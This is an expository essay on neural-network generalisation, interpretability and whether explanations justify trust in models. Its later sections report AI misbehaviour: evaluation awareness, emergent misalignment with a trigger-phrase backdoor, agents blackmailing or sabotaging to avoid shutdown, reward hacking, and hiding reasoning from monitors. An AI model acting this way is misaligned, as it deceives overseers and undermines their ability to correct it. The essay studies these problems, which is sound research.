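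Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to the averaging because a theory that works on average can still be wrong about a whole class of cases. They tested 24 measures on over 1.6 million pairs of experiments and judged each by its worst case. By that standard, no measure did better than chance, and each one got the effect of at least one change of settings wrong every time. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but all of them mispredicted the effects of changing width and depth in at least some cases. Judging by the worst case is harsh but fair for a theory that claims to be general, and it shows where the theory fails.

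Dziugaite and colleagues use a linear classifier to show that a valid bound can fail to explain generalisation. One standard bound on the classifier's error grows with the size of its weights. Doubling all the weights after training doubles the bound but leaves every prediction, and therefore the error, unchanged. The size of the weights reflects how hard the data were to separate, but it doesn't cause the classifier to generalise.

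The path norm, which combines the products of the weights along every path through a network, has a similar weakness. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) trained the image network ResNet-50 on pictures of clothing. With small training sets, switching to another optimiser at the same learning rate cut the path norm from about 100,000 to about 0.1, and lowering the learning rate raised it again. The test error barely changed. A well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure was more stable, but it gave nearly the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, although these datasets differ greatly in how hard they are for networks to learn.

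A bound based on the probability that random weights fit the training data tracked the difficulty of the datasets. Louis had helped develop this approach in the work on the parameter-function map. The bound does not depend on how the network was trained, so it is stable but cannot reflect feature learning. Zhang and Louis cite *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) as showing that no bound can be uniformly tight for overparameterised networks.

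Combining a measure of sharpness with one of complexity seems to help explain generalisation. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen such pairs in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* Suitable pairs explained much of the variation in several settings, but success depended heavily on how far the researchers perturbed the weights to measure sharpness. It is unclear whether fixing the remaining failures would require better measurements or a third factor.

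### Interactions between input variables

A single number for a whole network reveals little about what the network has learned. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University instead splits each output into parts and checks which of them carry over to new data. The parts are interactions between input variables, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*, define the interaction of a set S of variables as

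I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(x_T), summed over all subsets T of S.

Here v is the network's output, and x_T is the input with every variable outside T masked, usually by its average value. |S| is the number of variables in S, which the group calls the order of the interaction. For two variables the formula becomes

I({1, 2}) = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither).

*Technical Report* (2025), from the same group, gives the example of a network that recognises flamingos by red feathers together with a long beak. With invented numbers, its score for "flamingo" might be −2 with both masked, −1 with only the feathers visible, −1.5 with only the beak visible, and 2 with both visible. The feathers alone add 1 and the beak alone adds 0.5, but together they add 4. The interaction is the extra 4 − 1 − 0.5 = 2.5.

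Adding up the interactions among the visible variables always gives the network's exact output, for every way of masking the input. This is an algebraic identity that holds for any function, including an untrained network. The group treats it as a guarantee that interactions are faithful to the network, but it can't show that a network works by combining these parts. The finding that few interactions matter is more informative. In the networks that Zhou and colleagues examined, 80–95% of the interactions were close to zero.

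To test which interactions generalise, Zhou and colleagues averaged each interaction's effect over the training examples in a category, and again over the test examples. They measured similarity by taking the smaller of the two averages for each interaction, adding these up, and dividing by the sum of the larger ones. If two interactions average 3 and 1 in training and 2 and 1 in testing, the similarity is (2 + 1)/(3 + 1), or 0.75. On census records, television news data and handwritten digits, low-order interactions had more similar effects in training and testing than high-order ones.

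One reason is that noise compounds as more variables interact. An interaction of order m behaves roughly like a product of m factors, one for each variable. If the factors are independent, each with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.1, the product has a variance of 1.1ᵐ − 1, which is 0.21 for two variables and 1.59 for ten. A complex interaction can therefore raise a category's score in one image and lower it in a slightly different one. Zhou and colleagues proved that variance grows in this way under small random changes to the input, and they found the same roughly exponential growth in trained networks.

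They also trained networks with up to 30% of the labels wrong. Networks trained with more wrong labels had stronger high-order interactions and learned low-order ones more slowly. This result meets the standard set by the random-label experiment better than most complexity measures do, because the interactions differ between networks whose training differed only in the labels.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues later argued, in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025), that the interactions which fail to generalise are mostly of medium order. They divided training at the point where the gap between test loss and training loss starts to grow. Before that point, networks mostly removed the medium-order interactions left over from their random starting weights and kept simple ones, and afterwards new medium-order interactions appeared. This pattern arises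 partly because there are more possible groups of medium size. Ten image patches can form 252 different groups of five but only ten groups of one, so noise spread evenly over all groups would be concentrated in the middle orders.

The order of an interaction also depends on how researchers divide up the input. Zhou and colleagues point out that a large ball counts as more complex than a small one because it covers more pixels, although people find both equally easy to recognise. Simple interactions can also be shortcuts. For example, the star in the corner of the truck and plane photographs could fit into one patch.

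### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Networks with the same test accuracy can behave very differently on inputs unlike their training data, so predicting that behaviour is a harder test of an explanation. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a network could succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting. The two rules disagree on strings such as "())(", which the researchers kept for testing.

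Most of the networks followed one rule or the other fairly consistently. A third group accepted any unfamiliar string that began with an opening parenthesis. These networks could not have been using that rule on ordinary strings, because it accepts half of those it should reject. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the networks suppress it only on familiar inputs. If so, no test on familiar data would reveal it.

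Some attention heads marked the places in a string where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones. The researchers identified these heads using only ordinary strings, and networks that had them usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings. But ablation showed that some of the heads worked against the rule. In a second experiment, 79 language models turned English statements into questions. A similar attention pattern predicted which rule a model used, but removing the pattern changed nothing.

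An internal pattern can therefore predict behaviour without causing it, as a barometer predicts rain. Li and colleagues accept this and argue that prediction is a worthwhile goal in itself. But a successful forecast isn't enough to confirm a proposed mechanism. Li and colleagues also checked their forecasts against many networks trained on one task, which would be impractical for a large language model.

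Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, apply a similar idea to image classifiers tested on a new visual style. They extract a circuit for each category in each style and compare the circuits as graphs. Their score is the average similarity between circuits for the same category minus the average similarity between circuits for different categories. The score is high if a network recognises dogs in much the same way in two styles but recognises horses differently. Across 48 networks, the score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on a style left out of training, while a standard comparison of activations reached 0.58.

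Banerjee and colleagues also prove that the score recovers the true ranking of the networks, but only by assuming that networks which cope better with new styles have higher average scores. This assumption is most of what they need to show, and they support it mainly with the correlation itself. The proof also requires many sampled styles. If the difference between two networks' scores varies from style to style by as much as its average, the upper bound on the chance of ranking them wrongly is 1 divided by the number of styles, or 25% for the four styles in the main benchmark.

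Related work looks for other internal signs of generalisation. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) examines how consistently a language model uses the same circuit across a task, and *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) studies the geometry of representations.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found activity that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested so many points in the brain that some appeared to respond by chance. Méloux and colleagues named their paper after this experiment and collected similar cases from interpretability research. Maps of the pixels that matter to a network can look just as plausible after researchers randomise its weights. Sparse autoencoders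 find apparently meaningful features in transformers with random weights.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations, for example to predict whether a film review is positive. If it succeeds, they may conclude that the network represents sentiment. But a probe can also succeed on a network with random weights. Random layers transform their input without erasing the information in it, so reviews containing "awful" still produce different activations from reviews containing "wonderful", and the probe itself can learn which activations go with positive reviews.

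Méloux and colleagues propose comparing the trained network with randomised copies instead of with guessing. Researchers apply the same method to B copies and count how many, k, score at least as well as the trained network. The p-value is

p = (1 + k)/(B + 1).

If 20 copies all score lower than the trained network, p is 1/21, or 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If 3 of 100 copies match the network, p is 4/101, or 0.04.

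One experiment compared the language model BERT with 100 randomised copies. Every layer of the trained model predicted the sentiment of film reviews far better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better than the copies. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small language model, Pythia-160m. The representations of the words before the first layer accounted for about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. Training had therefore added some spatial information, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

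Méloux and colleagues call this test a low bar. The best control depends on the claim. Randomising all the weights tests whether training contributed anything, while randomising only the layers and keeping the word representations tests what the layers contributed. A network that has memorised random labels is a more demanding control for an explanation of generalisation.

A method can pass every control and still return one of several incompatible explanations. Suppose two units each copy the input, and the output is on if either unit is on. Removing the second unit doesn't change the output, so a circuit with only the first explains the behaviour completely. A circuit with only the second explains it equally well and is just as simple. Researchers can distinguish between the two circuits with a different intervention, leaving the input off and forcing the first unit on. The output then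 comes on, which the circuit with only the second unit can't explain. Real networks have many such redundant pathways, and more data of the same kind will not distinguish between explanations that rely on different ones.

Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they considered and how they measure error. They would then report how uncertain the result is and include all explanations that fit equally well. This would keep researchers from presenting an arbitrary choice as a discovery, although it would not make an ambiguous question answerable.

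### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Proofs make it harder to accept an explanation just because it is plausible, since every part of the network that the explanation leaves out weakens the result. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used reverse-engineered mechanisms to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers. Each network received four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. The researchers trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies, and ran all of them on each network. They used another 604 networks to check inputs of other lengths.

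The networks had one attention head and no other layers, and they all used the same mechanism. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to. If the input contains 60 and 50, 60 gets over 200,000 times as much attention as 50. The difference is much smaller for close numbers, so if the input is 60 and three 59s, only about 53% of the attention goes to 60.

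Running a network on all 64⁴, or 16.8 million, possible inputs can prove its accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. To cover the input (12, 35, 60, 20), it is enough to check inputs that keep the largest number and the last one and fill the other places with a single repeated value, such as (12, 12, 60, 20) and (35, 35, 60, 20). If the network is right on all of these, it must also be right on the original input. Even shorter proofs use the rest of the mechanism to check whole groups of inputs at once.

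| Method of proof | Operations | Proved accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check groups of these inputs together | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The true accuracy is the same in every row, so the lower figures reflect what the proofs leave out. A short proof can't examine the parts of the network that the explanation doesn't cover, so it has to assume that they reduce accuracy as much as possible. The proof in the last row finds the worst case of two terms separately, even when the two worst cases require the same input number to have different values. The better version moves most of that number's effect into one term.

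The bound can therefore be used to grade explanations. Some of the short proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of each number. Even when the proofs were equally long, they gave tighter bounds for networks in which this was closer to true. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it favours explanations that are both accurate and simple.

The main obstacle to proof is error with no visible structure. After Gross and colleagues extracted the main pattern from each weight matrix, the small remainder looked like noise. These remainders largely cancel when the network runs, but a proof has to allow for the possibility that they all add up. A hundred random errors of 0.01 typically add up to about 0.1, but in the worst case they add up to 1. When the researchers approximated each of the matrices behind the attention pattern separately, the worst-case error was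 orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. Errors can compound more in deeper networks. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel, and suggest replacing proofs with arguments about what typically happens.

These guarantees cover every input in a stated distribution and don't depend on the training data, whereas bounds based on description length rely on a random sample of training data. But someone has to specify the distribution and the right answer to each input. This is easy when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, but nobody has a formula for deciding whether a photograph shows a dog.

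Later work has extended the method to modular addition and to more general group operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that more detailed explanations again gave better bounds, and that the main barrier to applying the method to larger models is having to write each proof by hand. It explores deriving proofs from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with one set of features. The crosscoder's reconstructions became less accurate in deeper layers, which adds to the error that a proof has to account for.

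Other researchers try to prove narrower claims. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds guarantees to the automated search for circuits. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) starts from an attention mechanism that researchers have found on one input, and tries to prove that it persists for all inputs within a small distance. This addresses a weakness of circuit studies, which often rely on a few examples. In the first layer of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, the certified results differed from estimates based on random sampling by about 30 percentage points, mainly because the method kept only 128 of 6,144 terms in one of its approximations.

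## What an explanation of success adds to trust in a model

The proofs about transformers that find the largest of four numbers hold for every input in a stated range. Nobody can write such a proof for a large model, so anyone who wants to rely on such a model in unfamiliar conditions has to use a weaker argument, which has four steps.

1. The model succeeds on tests.
2. A known mechanism produces the success.
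3. That mechanism will also work on the new inputs.
4. No other mechanism will take over there.

Test results alone justify expecting success on more inputs of the same kind. The other steps deal with distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it receives after deployment. All four steps hold for the networks that learned modular addition. But researchers could run those networks on every possible input, so nobody needed the explanation to trust the answers.

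### How much a test result shows

A run of successes gives only a loose upper bound on a model's likely failure rate. If the model fails on a fraction p of inputs, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. So 3,000 consecutive passes justify 95% confidence that the model fails less than once in 1,000 inputs, provided the new inputs come from the same source as the tests.

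A model can score well on a single try and still be very inconsistent. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a family counted only if the model was consistently right across repeated tries and variants. Given several tries, these five models could find right answers in every family, so they were able to solve the problems but didn't do so reliably.

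The researchers kept only starting questions that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries, so failures are more common here than on easy questions in general. But even a model that gets each step right 97% of the time would complete a 20-step job without error only 54% of the time, if its failures are independent. An explanation of the model's success would also have to account for its failed tries.

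A model may also behave well on a test because it recognises the test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Google DeepMind's team, reports that Anthropic's existing alignment tests measured a misalignment rate of 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. (A model is misaligned to the extent that it acts against what its developers and users intend.) The model had become better at noticing when it was being tested, and when it noticed, it chose the most ethical action. Anthropic researchers found a direction in the activations that corresponded to this awareness, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to roughly 8%. This figure is a rough estimate, because the subtraction removed only part of the awareness and could have changed the model's behaviour in other ways.

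A model can recognise that it is being tested without saying so. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. Applied to Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model represented that it was in a test but didn't mention it. The training does not explicitly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked these cases with other methods. More tests of the same kind would not have exposed the problem, because the model would have passed them too.

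### What a partial explanation leaves out

Researchers can explain only part of what a large model does, and they measure how much by testing the explanation on ordinary inputs. The explained share may be quite different on new inputs. Suppose 1% of ordinary inputs depend on a component that nobody understands, but half of the new inputs do. The explanation would then look 99% complete in testing but cover only half of the new inputs, which are the ones people wanted it for.

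An explanation may leave out parts of a model that are inactive on all the data researchers have. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study inactive connections between features in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. A transformer's features affect one another through a shared list of numbers that is too short to give each feature its own place, so training can't set the connection between two features without disturbing others. As a result, two features that never occur together in the data can still have a strong connection. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between features went unused across millions of tokens.

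Deleting such connections makes sense when describing the model's ordinary behaviour, and Turner and colleagues hope that doing so would reveal the circuits the model actually learned. But it could be a mistake when judging how the model will handle unusual inputs. An input that activates the two features together for the first time would use the connection, and training put no pressure on that connection to have a sensible effect.

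A partial explanation is therefore better at undermining trust than at establishing it, because it can reveal a mechanism that will make the model fail in some conditions but can't show that the model has no such mechanisms. In their survey, Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. They also treat when mechanistic understanding is necessary as an open question.

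### A shortcut in chest X-rays

Even a fully understood mechanism may not work on new inputs, because it may rely on a shortcut. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general, like the coloured star in the photographs of trucks and planes. Shortcuts also occur in data that nobody has tampered with.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found one in medical images, in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They trained image networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and tested them on new X-rays from both places and from Indiana University's hospital network. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%).

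They measured success by the probability that a network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random X-ray without it. Guessing achieves 0.5 and a perfect network achieves 1. On new images from Mount Sinai and the NIH, the network scored 0.931. A method that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH one would have scored 0.861, because most of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and most of those without it came from the NIH. On images from Indiana, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the network scored 0.815. That figure is imprecise because Indiana had few cases of pneumonia, but the drop was larger than chance would explain.

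Networks trained only to detect which hospital an image came from identified it correctly for over 99.9% of the images. Images from different hospitals differ in many small ways, including the metal markers that technicians place next to the patient.

To check whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues selected training images so that both hospitals had the same rate. The network then did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the training hospitals. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network scored higher on new images from the training hospitals but not on those from Indiana. A developer who chose between these networks by their scores on images from the training hospitals would have picked the worse one.

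The network's method of recognising hospitals generalised very well to new images, but the relation between hospital and disease was different in Indiana. Judging whether a known mechanism will work on new inputs therefore requires some knowledge of the new conditions as well as of the network. The explanation makes this easier by showing which conditions matter. If a network relies on the hospital, anyone can check whether pneumonia rates differ between hospitals in the same way elsewhere, without running the network.

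### Narrow training with broad effects

A different mechanism can also take over on new inputs. This appears to have happened in some of the small transformers trained on parentheses, which applied a crude rule only to unfamiliar strings. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reported a large and unexpected case in language models.

Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning them. The fine-tuned model then gave misaligned answers to a selected set of open questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time. For instance, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice to someone who was bored. The original model gave no such answers to these questions. The rate was lower on a broader set of questions, and the effect varied between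 models.

In one control, the model was trained on examples in which the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The model did not become broadly misaligned. The effect therefore depended on what the code implied about the assistant, and it implied a harmful assistant only when the user didn't know about the security holes.

Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a certain phrase. This model was misaligned on other subjects too, but only when the phrase was present. Someone who tested it without knowing the phrase would have found nothing wrong, and an accurate explanation of its behaviour in those tests would have missed the mechanism behind the misalignment.

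A model could have fitted the 6,000 training examples just by learning to write insecure code. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why models don't do that. They used training data such as bad medical advice, and found that a model can learn to give bad advice on medicine alone, but only if training also penalises changes to its answers on other subjects. Compared with this narrow solution, the broad one, which also affects other subjects, reached a lower loss on the training data, was more efficient, and changed less when the researchers disturbed the model.

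This resembles the circuit-efficiency explanation of grokking, in which training favours the solution that achieves the same scores with smaller weights. A model trained on a great deal of text already represents people who intend harm. Strengthening that representation makes all the bad medical answers more likely at once, whereas the narrow solution must also limit the change to medicine. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a related OpenAI study of GPT-4o, found a "toxic persona" feature that strongly controlled the effect. A few hundred harmless examples were enough to reverse the effect.

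These explanations came after the fact. Soligo and colleagues report that experts in a survey had failed to predict emergent misalignment, although the idea that training tends to find efficient solutions was already familiar. That idea does little to help prediction unless one also knows which solutions are efficient for a particular model, which depends on what the model has already learned.

### Whether good behaviour carries over

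Bad behaviour can spread from code to everything else, but the evidence is mixed on whether good behaviour spreads as easily. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In these tests, the model works as an agent in an organisation and could achieve its goal, or avoid being shut down, by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

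The obvious remedy was to train the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the assistant did the right thing. The table compares this with training on other data for Claude Sonnet 4, using rates averaged over the three kinds of test.

| Training data | Tokens | Rate of misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
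| The same, with responses that reason about ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The model trained on advice never practised the situation in the tests, because in its training data a user faced the dilemma and the assistant only discussed it. It still did as well as a model trained on 28 times as much data closely resembling the tests, and it did best on a broader automated audit of misaligned behaviour. Training directly on the dilemmas did not reduce misalignment on held-out measures like this audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained this way, blackmailed almost nobody in the tests but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did. Training on a test is risky because it makes the test less able to detect a problem while leaving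 most of the problem in place.

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude drafted the advice, then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19%. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on the reasons for good behaviour generalises better than training on the behaviour alone.

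They also have a partial explanation of the original failure. Almost all the earlier safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, so in a dramatic story about an AI agent the model fell back on what it had learned from general text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. In other experiments, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs that behave well, few or none of which resembled the tests. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement from such documents survived later reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever scores well.

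*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows the dependence on earlier training even more clearly. Two models first trained on documents that described different values, then went through identical fine-tuning for alignment. They ended up with different values. The fine-tuning data were therefore compatible with more than one generalisation, and the earlier documents determined which one each model adopted.

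These successes have limits. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on small and medium-sized Claude models, and say they don't fully understand why the methods work. They add that a score of 0% on their tests doesn't guarantee the same result in other situations. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies of models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying the labels used to monitor AI. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the table, where the most obvious training data had the weakest effect.

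Oddly, training on insecure code changes a model much more broadly than training on good behaviour in a dilemma. This may be because insecure code is hard to reconcile with the model's existing character, so the model has to change its character to fit the code. A model that usually behaves well needs only a small adjustment to behave well in one more kind of dilemma. On this view, training on the advice worked better because a model can't easily learn to write a page of careful ethical reasoning through such a narrow adjustment.

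### Efficient solutions and intended ones

A preference for simple solutions would lead to the intended behaviour only if that behaviour were the simplest way to fit the training data. In the X-ray example it may not be, since the hospital can be easier to recognise than the disease. Language models have a further difficulty, because people or other models grade many of the training answers, and graders make mistakes.

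Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model trains on 10,000 graded answers, and in 200 cases the grader preferred a convincing wrong answer to the correct one. Under the rule "give the correct answer", those 200 cases are exceptions, and recording which they are takes about 1,400 bits. If the grader's mistakes follow a pattern, the rule "give the answer this grader will prefer" fits all 10,000 cases. By description length, a learner should therefore favour the second rule unless it takes over 1,400 bits more to state. Collecting more answers from the same grader strengthens this preference, because it adds exceptions to the first rule. Held-out answers marked by the same grader don't help either, because the second rule also scores better on them.

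This effect comes from mistakes that follow a pattern, because simplicity bias favours patterns of every kind. Random mistakes would not have this effect, since no rule could predict them.

Varied training data make a model less likely to learn narrow tricks, but they don't determine which general strategy it learns. As a rough example from reinforcement learning, if a training run consists of 1,000 updates in one environment, all of them can strengthen a trick that works only there. If the updates are split evenly among 100 environments, only 10 can strengthen a trick that works in just one, while all 1,000 can still strengthen any strategy that works everywhere.

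Varied training favours strategies that work in all the training environments. Careful, honest work is one such strategy, but so is finding out what earns reward and doing that. Kutasov and colleagues found that more varied safety training improved behaviour in their dilemmas, even when the only added variety was more complex instructions and tools that the model never needed. Such variety favours honest work if every environment rewards only that, but the model may learn to look for rewards if many of them also reward cheating. Kutasov and colleagues therefore do not claim that their methods would prevent a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage cheating.

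Developers can sometimes change which solution is the efficient one. Anthropic's *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained a model on examples of cheating on programming tests, with prompts that asked for the cheating. The model did not learn to cheat when nobody asked. It could fit the examples by following instructions, so training pushed it less towards cheating in general. The prompts that mentioned a computer security class in the study by Betley and colleagues worked the same way.

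### Reliability without explanation

Some philosophers think it is reasonable to trust AI systems that no one can explain. Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that how lithium affects mood is still uncertain. Trials had shown that both drugs worked. Many treatments based on a convincing theory, meanwhile, have turned out to be useless or harmful. London therefore recommends carefully testing a system's accuracy for a specific purpose rather than demanding explanations.

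In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defend a similar position for computer simulations. A simulation may have too many steps for anyone to follow, but people can still have good reason to believe its results if the process that produced them is reliable. Evidence of reliability includes agreement with measurements, agreement between different models, and past success with the same methods. On this view, a disorderly internal representation, like that of the network trained to draw a butterfly, doesn't matter if the network gives the right output.

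On the opposing view, a record of success is evidence only about the conditions in which it was established. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a case from the 1990s, when researchers trained several systems to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. One system, whose rules people could read, had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Asthma patients in the data had died less often because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. A neural network was more accurate, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned the same pattern and nobody could check.

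No test on the hospital records would have exposed this problem, because the pattern was real there. The pattern would have disappeared once hospitals began to use the system, since asthma patients would then have gone home instead of to intensive care. A defender of London's view could rightly answer that a trial on real patients would have revealed the problem, as trials do for drugs, but the trial would have done so by harming patients. An explanation can reveal such a problem before anyone runs a trial.

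A more basic objection to relying on mechanisms is what the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle (*Across the Boundaries*, 2008). To infer that a mechanism will work in new conditions, a researcher has to know that those conditions are similar in the relevant ways to the ones already studied. If learning this requires testing the mechanism in the new conditions, the test already shows whether it works there, and the explanation is unnecessary.

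Steel's solution is to compare only the stages where a difference is likely. Aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould, causes liver cancer in rats but hardly at all in mice. Researchers could not deliberately give it to people, but they could compare how the three species process it. At the important stages people were more like rats, which gave the researchers a reason to expect that aflatoxin causes cancer in humans too.

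Something similar is possible with neural networks. If researchers know which circuit produces the right answers on familiar inputs, they can check whether the same circuit is active on unfamiliar ones. Unlike a test of accuracy, this check doesn't require them to know the right answers. It could show that the model is doing something different, but, as in the X-ray example, it would not show that the circuit's answer is right. So London is right about systems that are used in conditions close to those they were tested in. For an AI agent that takes on new kinds of work every month, a record of past success is weaker evidence, and an explanation has more to add if researchers can get one.

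### Two teams change their priorities

Two of the best-known interpretability teams have given up complete explanations as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced this change in December 2025. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach, and the field's successes had come from incomplete but useful understanding. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, no longer sees a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking, according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him.

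One of the team's reasons bears on whether explaining a model's success justifies trusting it. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and predicted that a classifier built from their features would cope better with inputs unlike its training data, because a person could understand what it used. This prediction was mostly wrong, so readable parts do not by themselves make a method robust to distribution shift. The team also thought it had measured the wrong things, such as how accurately the features reconstructed the activations, since nobody knew how a given amount of error affected understanding.

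The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable and chosen so that success would be real evidence of progress towards safety. Its main example is subtracting the representation of test awareness from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nanda (2025) notes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this simple method worked better than more complex ones. The researchers only needed to know where the model represented that it was being tested, not how it recognised the test.

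Anthropic's team, which had pursued full reverse-engineering for longer, described a similar change a year later. Lindsey says the team now concentrates on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and points to recent models to explain why. People can often catch misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were representing at the time. The team still studies how models think and generalise, but at several levels of detail instead of only the smallest parts.

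Some researchers object that a field can neglect understanding if it judges everything by immediate usefulness. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that methods which look inside a model have extra overhead, yet must compete on proxy tasks with methods that don't. The work that survives this competition may not be the work that produced understanding. In the discussion of the DeepMind post, one commenter doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and thought that a demand for results within ten years would have discouraged them. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. The DeepMind team does not say that ambitious work should stop, and accepts that it might succeed with more time and investment. Some of the evidence that neurons in large models are readable appeared after the team's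 announcement, and makes that success somewhat more likely.

The choice between the two kinds of work depends on which step of the argument for trust researchers want to support. Partial knowledge of a model is enough for monitoring and investigation to reveal that it recognised a test, relied on a shortcut or represented an intention to deceive. Practical work can keep finding such mechanisms, but showing that no other mechanism will take over in new conditions would require a nearly complete account of the model, because researchers would have to rule out everything else it might do.
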